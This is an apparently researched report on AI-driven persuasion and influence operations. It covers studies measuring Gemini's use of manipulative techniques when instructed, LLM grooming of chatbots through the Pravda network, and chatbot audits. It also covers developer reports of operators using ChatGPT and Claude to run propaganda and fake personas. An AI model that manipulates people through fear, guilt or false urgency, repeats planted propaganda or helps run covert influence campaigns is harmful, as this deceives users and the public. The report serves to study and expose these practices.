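The study distinguishes a model's propensity to manipulate, or how often it tries, from its efficacy, or how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight techniques: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning a group of people, casting doubt on other sources, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told Gemini to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal.

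The explicit instructions made manipulative replies more than three times as common, but raised the share of people who changed sides on a policy only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. Appeals to fear or guilt may even have put people off, since participants were less likely to come round to the chatbot's view in conversations that included them. They were more likely to come round in conversations where the chatbot maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to fear because the other person is already resisting.

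A developer could therefore improve a model's propensity score by training it not to use fear and guilt, without making the model any less persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues still think propensity is worth measuring, because in their view an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails. Developers can also measure propensity before they release a model.

The percentages are less exact than they look. The judging model was correct on 95% of clear examples but matched human ratings on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the difficult cases barely agreed with the model, scoring 0.15 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with lay raters was slightly below zero, and an automated count can't be very precise if people disagree on what counts as an appeal to fear.

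The team also ran conversations in which a language model played the participant. Manipulation appeared in 64.5% of replies with explicit instructions and 22.3% with only a covert goal. A company that tested only on simulated users would get more than twice the rates found with real people. When Gemini only had to help the simulated user reach a decision, the rate was 1.9%, so most of the manipulation seems to come from giving the model a side to argue.

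### Health and India

In health, the chatbot with only a covert goal did worse than the cards. Among people who already leaned towards the supplement it was promoting, or had no preference, 50% of those who used the chatbot became much more convinced, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. Becoming much more convinced meant moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The 8-point gap is larger than chance would easily explain, but the similar gap among people who changed sides is not.

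Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants rated it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. The health cards may also have been unusually persuasive, because they were reviews from people who had tried the supplements, while the finance cards summarised analysts' opinions. The cards may therefore explain the result better than people's resistance to bad medical advice does.

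Indian participants responded differently from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, they were more likely to sign, donate or pay, even though fewer of them became more convinced of a view they already held. These comparisons combine people who talked to Gemini with people who read the cards, so they aren't evidence that Gemini had more influence over Indian participants. They are still a good reason not to assume that results from British adults apply in India.

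The study covers only text conversations in which the model is the manipulator. It doesn't test how well Gemini writes material for someone else to post, which might be more useful to an influence operation. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the results don't necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory. DeepMind plans to test audio, video and images next, and is looking for an ethical way to test conversations about deeply held beliefs.

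### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if a model has them. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and a DeepMind representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company had developed new tests for it. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold for harmful manipulation at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where severe harm could reasonably be expected to result.

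Google calls this threshold exploratory and doesn't say how large a change must be to count as "substantial". The framework recommends the same protection against theft for a model that reaches the threshold as for one that gives significant help with cyberattacks. Google argues against stronger protection on the grounds that manipulation causes harm more slowly and society has other defences against it.

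Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google compared it with Gemini 2.5 Pro in a study of 610 people in the UK. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the new model used manipulative techniques more often but was not significantly more effective, so Google concluded that it was below the threshold. However, a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. If the 421 people who talked to a chatbot were split evenly between the two models, the share who changed their minds would have to differ by about ten percentage points for the result to be statistically significant.

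Google gave the subject much more space in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation and seven to cybersecurity. The manipulation assessment includes independent external tests. But the chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and none for manipulation. Google seems to have put more work into measuring the model's ability to manipulate than into testing protections against it.

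Elon Musk's company xAI also lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but tests it with a word game called MakeMeSay. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword. The first model can't use the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports that Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI concludes that the new model's persuasive abilities pose no significant risk.

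That conclusion is hard to accept, because no people took part and the opponent was a small model without extended reasoning. The older Grok 4 won only 13% of its games, yet it shifted Americans' support for a policy by 10 to 14 points in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A model can evidently do poorly at the word game and still be very persuasive. More worryingly, the same document reports that Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of test scenarios when an operator's standing instructions encouraged misuse, up from 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to the new model's greater obedience to operators' instructions. Someone setting up a manipulative chatbot would also use such instructions.

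Some developers have left persuasion out of their frameworks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tracked it from 2023 but removed it in April 2025. The company limited its framework to severe, measurable harms that would be either sudden or irreversible, and chose to address persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in 2024 that very persuasive models could be risky but that the capability was not yet understood well enough to include. This reason is weaker now that DeepMind has published a method and the materials to repeat it. OpenAI's reason is similar to Google's point about speed, but slow harm can also be harder to notice.

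European rules make these omissions matter less in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most advanced models, so a signatory that drops persuasion from its own framework must still assess it for Europe.

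Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code and the Act, which bans some manipulative systems, define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to measure it, so they have to use small stakes, such as the dollar in the finance studies, in place of someone's savings.

### How LLM grooming would work

All these tests concern models instructed to persuade. A chatbot can also mislead people by repeating propaganda from the web, even if neither its developer nor its user instructed it to. LLM (large language model) grooming is the attempt to cause this by flooding the web with material for models to learn or retrieve.

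Propaganda reaches a model more slowly through training. Developers collect large amounts of text with web crawlers, programs that copy pages automatically, and a model learns patterns from that text. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that fabricated stories published in large enough numbers could become part of a model the next time its developer retrains it. The propagandist would not control when this happened. Many developers also filter their data and remove duplicate pages, so a thousand copies of an article may have little more effect than one.

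Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers faster through live search than through training data. Many chatbots look up recent events on the web and write an answer from the pages they find. Suppose a propaganda network publishes a false story on 150 sites that a Moldovan mayor has bought a villa in Spain, and no newspaper publishes a denial. When someone asks a chatbot about the villa, the search may return only copies of the story, and the chatbot may treat them as independent confirmation. This can happen within hours of publication, but the developer can stop it quickly by blocking the sites.

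There is some evidence that states influence what models learn in training, though not necessarily by grooming. A study in Nature, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), found that models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. The researchers attribute the Chinese result to the government's control of the media. If they are right, a government that controls its national press may not need fake websites to influence what models write in its language.

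### The Pravda network

The usual example of LLM grooming is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Danshyna's *Don’t ask ChatGPT* reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in one year. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, traced its administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, told Axios (*Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025) that the network aims to influence chatbots more than to sway people directly. Schroeder and colleagues reach a similar view because the sites are awkward to read, have few human visitors and carry the same articles across many web addresses, which makes sense if they are meant for web crawlers. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is circumstantial, since a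 contractor paid by the article might build similar sites.

NewsGuard's best-known audit, in March 2025, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. Later that year, six of ten chatbots presented a fabricated story about the speaker of Moldova's parliament as fact, The Decoder reported. Microsoft's Copilot had stopped quoting Pravda sites in March, but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social platform. This looks like a problem with live search, which blocking a list of websites only partly solves.

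Even so, a chatbot that repeats one of these stories hasn't necessarily been groomed. The network mostly republishes claims that also circulate in Russian state media and on social platforms, so the chatbot could have found the story elsewhere. Academics tested this in 2025 with 13 prompts and four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to warn that the claim was disputed. The references were concentrated in answers to questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The academics concluded that such gaps were probably a bigger problem than foreign manipulation, but they called their audit preliminary and narrow.

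The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can deliberately publish on topics that have little reliable coverage. Developers should filter out propaganda if its volume is the problem, but if the problem is missing coverage, filtering would leave the chatbot with no sources to draw on, and somebody would need to publish an accurate account.

### Why the audits disagree

The March 2025 audit and the academic one differ mainly in their prompts. NewsGuard used three kinds for each false story: a neutral question about whether it was true, a leading question that assumed it was, and a "malign" request to write something promoting it. About two-thirds of the prompts therefore either assumed the false story was true or requested content promoting it.

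Suppose a chatbot repeats false stories in answer to 10% of neutral prompts, 20% of leading ones and 70% of malign ones. Its failure rate in an audit with equal numbers of each would be about 33%. The same chatbot's rate would be 15% without the malign prompts and 10% with neutral prompts alone. Malign prompts are useful for testing whether a model will help a propagandist, but they give little indication of what an ordinary user will see.

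| Audit | Chatbots | Material | Wording of prompts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network | Neutral, leading and malign | 33% |
| Academic audit, 2025 | 4 | 13 prompts, some on poorly covered topics | Questions about the claims | 5% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 | 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran | Neutral and leading | About 25% |

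Results also depend on which stories are tested. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, but its ten claims came from the news in general, not only from foreign propaganda. When NewsGuard tested Claude on Pravda stories in May 2025, it gave false information in response to 3 of 45 prompts. In a 2026 test, it did so for 4 of 10 claims from Iranian state outlets and pro-Iran sources. Claude may have become worse, or the war stories in the 2026 test may have been harder to check because they were only days old.

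Scoring is another source of disagreement, because some answers repeat a false story and then add a warning. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the magazine Le Point, which had published no such report. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, it added that it could find no official confirmation. An auditor could score this answer as a failure or a partial success.

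### The newest audit

NPR, the American public broadcaster, ran the July 2026 audit with NewsGuard. They put 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the false story at the start, analyse the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the answers met all three conditions. For example, every chatbot corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

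Unlike earlier audits, this one also compared chatbots with search engines. NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically. This standard was lenient, because one good link was enough to pass even if the user never clicked on it. The chatbots still left false stories unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but those from Microsoft's Bing usually did not.

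Chatbots and search engines linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites at mostly similar rates, so the chatbots probably did better because of how they handled what they found. ChatGPT, for instance, noted that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Claude was less consistent, and its failed answers included state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues supports the argument about gaps in coverage, finding that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

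Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. That is a fair point about how many people are affected, because no audit measures how often people ask about these stories. If one user in 10,000 asked about a story and a quarter of the answers were wrong, 25 users per million would get a false answer. The number could be much higher during a war or just before an election, when many people have the same question and there are still few reliable reports.

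## Investigations of real influence operations that used AI

The company that runs a chatbot can look up what propagandists have asked it to do, while an audit can test whether it would help them. OpenAI has published reports on such users since 2024. Its investigators ban the accounts and search social media for posts that match the text ChatGPT wrote for those users. Outside researchers can rarely connect a private request with a public post in this way.

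OpenAI rates how far an operation spread using the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined the company. Category 1 covers operations that stay on one platform and don't spread beyond their own accounts. Category 3 operations have reached several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 operations are those that mainstream media have picked up. Category 6, the highest, covers operations that prompt a government to act or that call for violence.

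### China's "cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement. The plan included negative comments, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents, and posts to stir up anger about American tariffs. The model refused to help. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, so the operation had apparently gone ahead with other tools.

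The status report mentioned a hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators then found on several platforms. None of the YouTube videos had more than four views, most of the posts on X had no engagement, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so the investigators probably saw only part of the operation.

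The user's other reports described a much bigger programme, with 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere and thousands of fake accounts. The teams reportedly ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers. One unit claimed to have published more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments.

Much of this work was meant to silence particular people, so engagement is the wrong way to measure its success. A harassment campaign can succeed without any public audience if its target stops posting, and the user claimed that some targets had. The user also said that operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, filed thousands of complaints to get another critic, Hui Bo, restricted on X, and posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident who apparently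 lived in the United States. Some of these claims are credible, since Voice of America had reported the false news of Jie's death in 2023 and X had restricted Hui's account by November 2025, although OpenAI couldn't confirm why.

### Planted articles and borrowed audiences

The same report covers three operations that tried to reach the public. OpenAI calls one of them "Trolling Stone" because it attacked the Argentine edition of Rolling Stone magazine. Its users, in countries from Pakistan to Uruguay, defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. They used ChatGPT to write short news items for Facebook pages that posed as Argentine outlets, and comments to post under the operation's own articles. The pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts drew fewer than ten reactions each. But some regional news sites in Argentina published the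 operation's articles, which put it at the low end of Category 4.

"No Bell", which probably originated in Russia, had similar success with African news sites. Many of its articles carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in Norwegian academic records, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. Meta, which owns Facebook, had tipped off OpenAI and removed the operation's pages, the largest of which had about 3,000 followers.

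"Fish Food" had a large audience from the start because it wrote material for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. One prompt produced seven posts, six of which appeared on X under different accounts. The post from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while the post from an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concludes that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI. That is a fair explanation of the gap, but ChatGPT wrote all six posts, so the comparison can't show whether a human writer would have done better.

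The Breakout Scale measures how an operation spreads between communities, not how many people it reaches. It puts Fish Food only in Category 3 because no mainstream outlet repeated its content. Trolling Stone ranks higher, although far fewer people may have seen it.

### Chinese accounts in the American debate about AI

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that posed as ordinary people on X. The operators of one group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and posted them with links to genuine news stories. ChatGPT refused their requests for personal attacks on a Chinese dissident.

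The other group attacked American tariffs and technology policy and asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. One user described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Most of the posts from both groups got little or no engagement, and OpenAI rated the activity Category 1.

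OpenAI had an interest in this case, both as a target and as a company that depends on new data centres. It calls data centres a foundation of American technological leadership, though it accepts that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed data centre construction in their area. A few cartoons that almost nobody saw can't explain that figure. A more realistic danger is that supporters of data centres will use the Chinese accounts to dismiss local opponents who have never seen them.

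### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI traced some AI-written social media posts to a more elaborate Russian campaign, which it describes in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel and a website dating from February 2025. On the site, the institute claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favourably, along with hostile reports on France, Germany and the European Union.

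The operators used ChatGPT mainly to advertise the site and to hide signs that they were Russian. It contributed little to the institute's articles. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Other texts seem to be machine translations from a Slavic language, including one that calls Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

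The institute's own accounts had few subscribers, but Telegram channels connected with the operators generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. A handful of real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute, and OpenAI couldn't determine how they were related to the operators in Russia.

Other developers have found influence operations that were more automated. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the personas' posts and decided when each account should comment on, like or share a real person's post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their content went viral.

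### The GoLaxy documents

In April 2025 Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link to 399 pages of leaked GoLaxy documents. GoLaxy is a Beijing company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and Benson have since made the documents public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The documents describe a system that collects social media data, profiles individuals, and supplies messages for fake accounts designed to avoid detection. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes "an army of AI personas" that is already operational.

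The documents' strongest evidence is of data collection. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that GoLaxy's database has about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person on the island, and files on 170 Taiwanese politicians. Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson wrote in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that the company had also profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress.

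According to a summary in the AI Incident Database (2025), GoLaxy tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong in 2020 and later used fake Facebook accounts to praise China's Zero Covid policy. It also reportedly recommended messages to weaken Taiwan's ruling party before the January 2024 election. GoLaxy denies providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong or Taiwan. Defense One (2025) notes that there is no public confirmation that the Chinese government directly controls the company.

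It is less certain how much of this work involved generative AI. In a podcast discussion, *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), Goldstein explains that the documents show older kinds of neural network. He and Benson inferred the move to generative AI partly from the company's partnership with DeepSeek. Ohlberg (2026) adds in *Outsourcing Influence* that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and didn't yet seem to be part of sophisticated campaigns. Most systems of this kind still depend on human operators. The Record's term "army" therefore seems stronger than the evidence supports.

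Ohlberg also explains that such companies exist because the Chinese government in 2016 made officials at every level responsible for responding quickly to online criticism. Courts, hospitals and universities then began to buy monitoring services. Many firms compete for this work, and some now offer to cover Western platforms too. They have had trouble finding staff who write foreign languages well, so language models probably help them more abroad than at home. Some documents from this market are probably sales material, which may describe products a company hopes to build as if they already worked.

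### One website before and after AI

The best evidence of how AI changes influence operations comes from a single site, DC Weekly, which posed as an American news outlet. It belonged to CopyCop, a network of sites that spreads stories for the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516. In September 2023, DC Weekly began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from other outlets. In the 2025 paper *Generative Propaganda*, Morgan Wack and three colleagues compared the site's output before and after the change.

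After the switch to AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI seems to have increased the site's output without making the articles less persuasive, though the operators may have expanded for other reasons at the same time.

DC Weekly also shows that an obscure site can have a large effect on public debate. In late 2023 it published a false story that associates of President Zelensky had bought two yachts with American aid money. Some members of Congress repeated the claim while debating further aid to Ukraine. The story depended on politicians to reach a wider public, and language models had little to do with that.

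Investigators often identify AI-generated text through the operators' mistakes. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), a study of documents from the Storm-1516 campaign, uses two kinds: instructions to the model left in published text, and wording that recurs across documents. Operators who proofread more carefully would leave less of this evidence.

### Two American elections compared

Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, look for a similar change across a whole platform. They compare 1,063 posts made during a presidential debate in September 2016 with 132,923 made during one in September 2024, all on X (called Twitter until 2023) and over the same seven hours of the evening. They used software to group posts with similar meanings, then measured how many were original, how far their wording overlapped and how often they appeared in the same second.

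They compared wording with the Jaccard score, which divides the number of words two posts share by the number of distinct words across the two. Identical posts score 1. "Taylor Swift endorsed Kamala Harris" and "Taylor Swift backs Kamala Harris tonight" share four of their seven distinct words, so they score 4/7, or 0.57.

| Measure | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 59% | 93% |
| Retweets | 40% | 0.01% |
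| Average Jaccard score within a group | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Posts sharing a second with another post, any subject (equal-sized samples) | 91% | 8% |
| Posts sharing a second with another in the most synchronised group | 13% | 63% |

Cho and Yoon suggest that operators used to repeat one message many times, but now generate many versions of it and post them together to support a particular narrative. If so, software that looks for identical posts would miss the newer operations.

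The data can't support that conclusion because the 2016 posts came from known Russian troll accounts and the 2024 posts from a general collection of tweets about the election. Any difference between them may only reflect how trolls differ from everyone else. One 2024 group consisted of posts about Taylor Swift's endorsement of Harris, which thousands of real people and newsrooms would describe in their own words. Ordinary users retweet constantly, so the near-absence of retweets in 2024 probably means that the collection left most of them out.

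The timing figures have a similar problem. To match the size of the 2016 set, Cho and Yoon randomly sampled about one in 125 of the 2024 posts. The full set averaged about five posts a second, so the sampling removed most of the overlap. If the 1,063 sampled posts were spread at random over seven hours, about 22 pairs would share a second by chance. The sample had 42 seconds with more than one post, which is not a large excess for a debate night, when the posting rate rises and falls.

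In the study's most striking result, 26 posts on one subject appeared in the same second in 2024. Automation may well explain this, but bots could post simultaneously long before language models existed. Cho and Yoon acknowledge that their study doesn't confirm generative AI as the cause. Generative AI is a plausible explanation, but DC Weekly is better evidence of its use.

### A forged video during an air strike

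On 23 June 2025, during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, Israeli forces bombed Evin Prison in Tehran. While the strikes were apparently still under way, an account on X posted a video of an explosion at the prison gate. Several news organisations shared it before specialists concluded that it was probably AI-generated.

The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later traced the video to a network of more than 50 fake accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. It judged that the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor under its close supervision. An important reason was that whoever made the video seemed to have known about the attack in advance. The timing is circumstantial evidence, but it is hard to explain otherwise.

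The video was convincing partly because the attack was real. A reporter who checked for an explosion at the prison would have confirmed that one had occurred. Most of the network's posts attracted little genuine engagement, though some had tens of thousands of views.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI openly and on a much larger budget. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had counted 220 videos made at least partly with AI. Rogelberg reports that campaigns and political groups had spent more than $137 million on them, compared with less than $50,000 on AI-made advertisements in 2024. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a later total of $187 million and attributes 90% of the advertisements to Republican-affiliated groups.

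The October advertising figures come to about $620,000 per video. The most ambitious African campaign that the Rybar user sketched had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 for a year. But the October totals include videos in which AI only replaced stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, so they don't measure spending on deception.

Some of the advertisements were deceptive. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran one in which an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. In an earlier advertisement by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee, a fake Talarico recited social media posts that the real one had written years before. Reuters (2026) reports that the words "AI-generated" appeared in the corner in small, easily missed type. The posts were real, but Talarico never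 spoke them on camera, so the advertisement counts as manipulation, like the accurate leaflet under a forged masthead.

More than 70% of the 220 videos carried no notice that they contained AI, and no federal rule required one. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* counts more than 30 states with a law on AI in political advertising by June 2026, most commonly a requirement to label deepfakes. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this patchwork of laws for the missing notices. A video with AI scenery but no fake person might need no label even in a state with such a law.

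The true share of AI advertisements without a label is probably higher. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that researchers found the advertisements through news reports, their own viewing and searches for AI disclaimers. Searching for disclaimers finds only labelled videos, and people can easily miss realistic AI footage in unlabelled ones. The project calls its totals an undercount.

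These advertisements are not covert influence operations in the usual sense, because voters can generally find out who paid for them. But they show that deceptive videos can also come from domestic campaigns, which can buy the audience that most foreign operators lack.

### What the cases have in common

| Operation | Likely operator | Main use of AI | Visible reach | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
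| Campaign against Takaichi | Chinese law enforcement | Memes; ChatGPT refused to plan it but edited reports | At most 108 views for an image | User's reports to ChatGPT |
| Trolling Stone | For-hire and Russian-speaking users | Articles, comments, translation | Hundreds of followers; regional news sites | ChatGPT accounts |
| No Bell | Russian | Articles, some under a false name | About 3,000 followers; African news sites | Lead from Meta |
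| Fish Food | Linked to Rybar | Posts and translation | Over 150,000 views for one post | ChatGPT accounts |
| Data centre campaign | Chinese company | Comments and images | Little or none | ChatGPT accounts |
| Tariff campaign | Chinese, exact body unknown | Comments and cartoons | Little or none | ChatGPT accounts |
| Burke Institute | Russian | Promotional posts and logos | Telegram channels of 10,000–20,000 followers | AI-written posts |
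| Personas for hire | Commercial operator | Writing posts and directing accounts | Contact with tens of thousands of users | Claude accounts |
| GoLaxy | Chinese company | Profiling; generative AI mostly in testing | Unknown | Leak |
| DC Weekly | Linked to Russia | Rewriting news | One story reached Congress | Academic research |
| Evin Prison video | Probably Israeli | Forged video | Shared by news organisations | Timing and visual analysis |

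In most of these cases, operators used AI for routine office work, such as writing, translating, creating images and editing progress reports for managers. AI didn't give them an audience. The operators who reached many people already had followers or persuaded a news outlet or politician to repeat their material.

Except for Anthropic's personas, these operators mostly published short posts and articles. None is known to have held the long, argumentative conversations that moved opinions most in controlled experiments. Criminals have made more use of conversation. OpenAI's February report describes a scam, probably based in Cambodia, in which a chatbot posed as the receptionist of a dating service for Indonesian men. Human staff then used ChatGPT to press the victims for money. The scammers' records suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars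 a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. Propagandists seldom learn what their readers came to believe, so they lack the feedback that scammers get from each payment about which conversations work.

### What investigators miss

Investigators found all these operations, and the ones they missed may be different. Suppose there are 50 careless operations and 50 careful ones, and investigators catch 80% of the careless and 10% of the careful. They will know of 40 careless operations and five careful ones, and might conclude that nearly 90% of operations are careless when the true figure is half. If careful operators are also better at finding an audience, the known cases will make AI propaganda look less effective than it is. The known cases could also make it look more effective than it is, because an operation that reaches millions of people attracts more investigators.

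AI developers see only what people do with the developers' own models. OpenAI knew about DeepSeek and Qwen in the Chinese operations only because a user mentioned them to ChatGPT, and it cannot see what people do with a model running on a police department's computers. The two groups in its June report had used an American model to criticise American AI, which OpenAI found ironic. Operators who used a Chinese model for the same purpose would not have appeared in the report.

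Social media platforms can find fake accounts regardless of which model wrote the posts, but their figures are also hard to check. Ohlberg mentions a claim by X's head of product that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on the platform, but doesn't vouch for it. Bans don't show how many fake accounts investigators have missed.

Operators' own records have a different bias, since staff have reason to exaggerate to their managers. The user behind the "cyber special operations" claimed that dissidents had lost followers or given up posting. OpenAI found that three accounts the user had described as targets were still active at the end of November 2025, although X had restricted one of them.

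Finally, reach is much easier to measure than changes in belief. Some of the Rybar post's 150,000 views may have come from bots, people who scrolled past it and followers who already agreed with it. OpenAI could trace the post to the prompt that produced it, but could not show that the post changed anyone's opinion.

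## Field studies of what influence operations do to a population

To find out whether an operation changed a population, researchers have to know who saw the material and what those people would have believed or done without it. Operators don't disclose whom they reached, and few ethics boards would approve showing covert foreign propaganda to randomly chosen voters before a close election. Most field studies therefore compare people who happened to see a lot of the material with people who saw little, and try to adjust for other differences between the two groups.

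### The Russian Twitter campaign of 2016

During the 2016 American presidential campaign, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with close links to the government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. US investigators concluded that it aimed to help Donald Trump and deepen political divisions. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest test of whether its tweets worked.

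The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again in late October, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The participants also shared their account names, which the researchers used to list everyone each participant followed. The researchers collected the 1.2 billion posts and retweets those accounts had made in the eight months before the election, and searched these for posts from accounts that Twitter later linked to the agency. "Exposure" in the study therefore means that a post was available in someone's feed, whether or not the person read it.

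About 32 million Americans had at least one of the Russian campaign's posts in their feeds, but 1% of the study's participants accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. That 1% was about 15 people, and the study's totals imply that they had roughly 30,000 Russian posts each. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant had four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median participant had none. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already leaned towards Trump.

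Eady and colleagues compared each person's later answers with the same person's answers in April, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as age. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not change their positions on eight policy issues any differently from people with fewer. Nor did they come to see the candidates as further apart, or move towards Trump. For all but one of 18 outcomes on issues and polarisation, the team could rule out effects above 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect. For votes, the best estimate was a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78.

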